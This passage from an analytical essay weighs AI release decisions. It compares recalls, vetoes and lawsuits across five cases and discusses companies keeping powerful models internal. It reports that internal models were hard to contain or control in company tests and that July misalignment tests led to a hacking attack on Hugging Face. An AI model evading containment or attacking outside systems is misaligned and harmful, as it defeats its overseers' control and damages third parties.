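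The consequences were still unequal. The House members asked for information and a briefing, while California is seeking OpenAI's profits. This is partly because of who was at fault in each case, since a state can sue a company for endangering the public much more easily than anyone can sue a government for being too careful. It would also be odd for a hacking attack and a 19-day loss of service to bring equal penalties.

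Complaints seem to have depended mostly on whether people already had the product. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days when the government stopped it, but that was long enough for people to object. Mythos Preview, which the public never had, was kept out of general use for three times as long as the June shutdown lasted, with less protest. This suggests that a regulator who can recall a model will hear about false alarms, while one who vetoes models before release will hear mainly from developers. Developers are louder than patients, but they also complain about justified vetoes.

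Five cases cannot establish any of this firmly, and they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The decisions about Mythos Preview and Fable 5 also concerned people misusing a model, not a model pursuing its own aims. Only the two July tests produced clear misalignment warnings, and both were cases of going ahead. No company or government in the five cases held back a particular model because of a misalignment warning, which is the decision where a false alarm would be hardest to recognise. Anthropic's statement on the June order gave the number of users but did not estimate what they had lost, so the volume of complaint is a poor guide to the harm.

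### Models that never leave the company

Misalignment may already be a reason for keeping models out of public use. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests, both companies had difficulty containing or controlling models far more powerful than their public ones. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future models for the companies' own use.

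OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The Hugging Face attack supports this last point, because the July tests that led to the attack included a model OpenAI was using only internally.

Employees are among the few people who can see both sides of such a decision, since they know what the model can do and how it has behaved. Some have already gone public. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both companies, resigned from Anthropic and accused both of caring more about beating their rivals than about safety. Senators opened their inquiries into OpenAI two days later, and ABC News reported that they appeared to be responding partly to concerns like his. If a company keeps its best models to itself, customers won't know what they are missing,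 and outsiders may never hear of a dangerous model until it causes harm elsewhere. The public would then depend on employees to reveal either a needless delay or a dangerous model.
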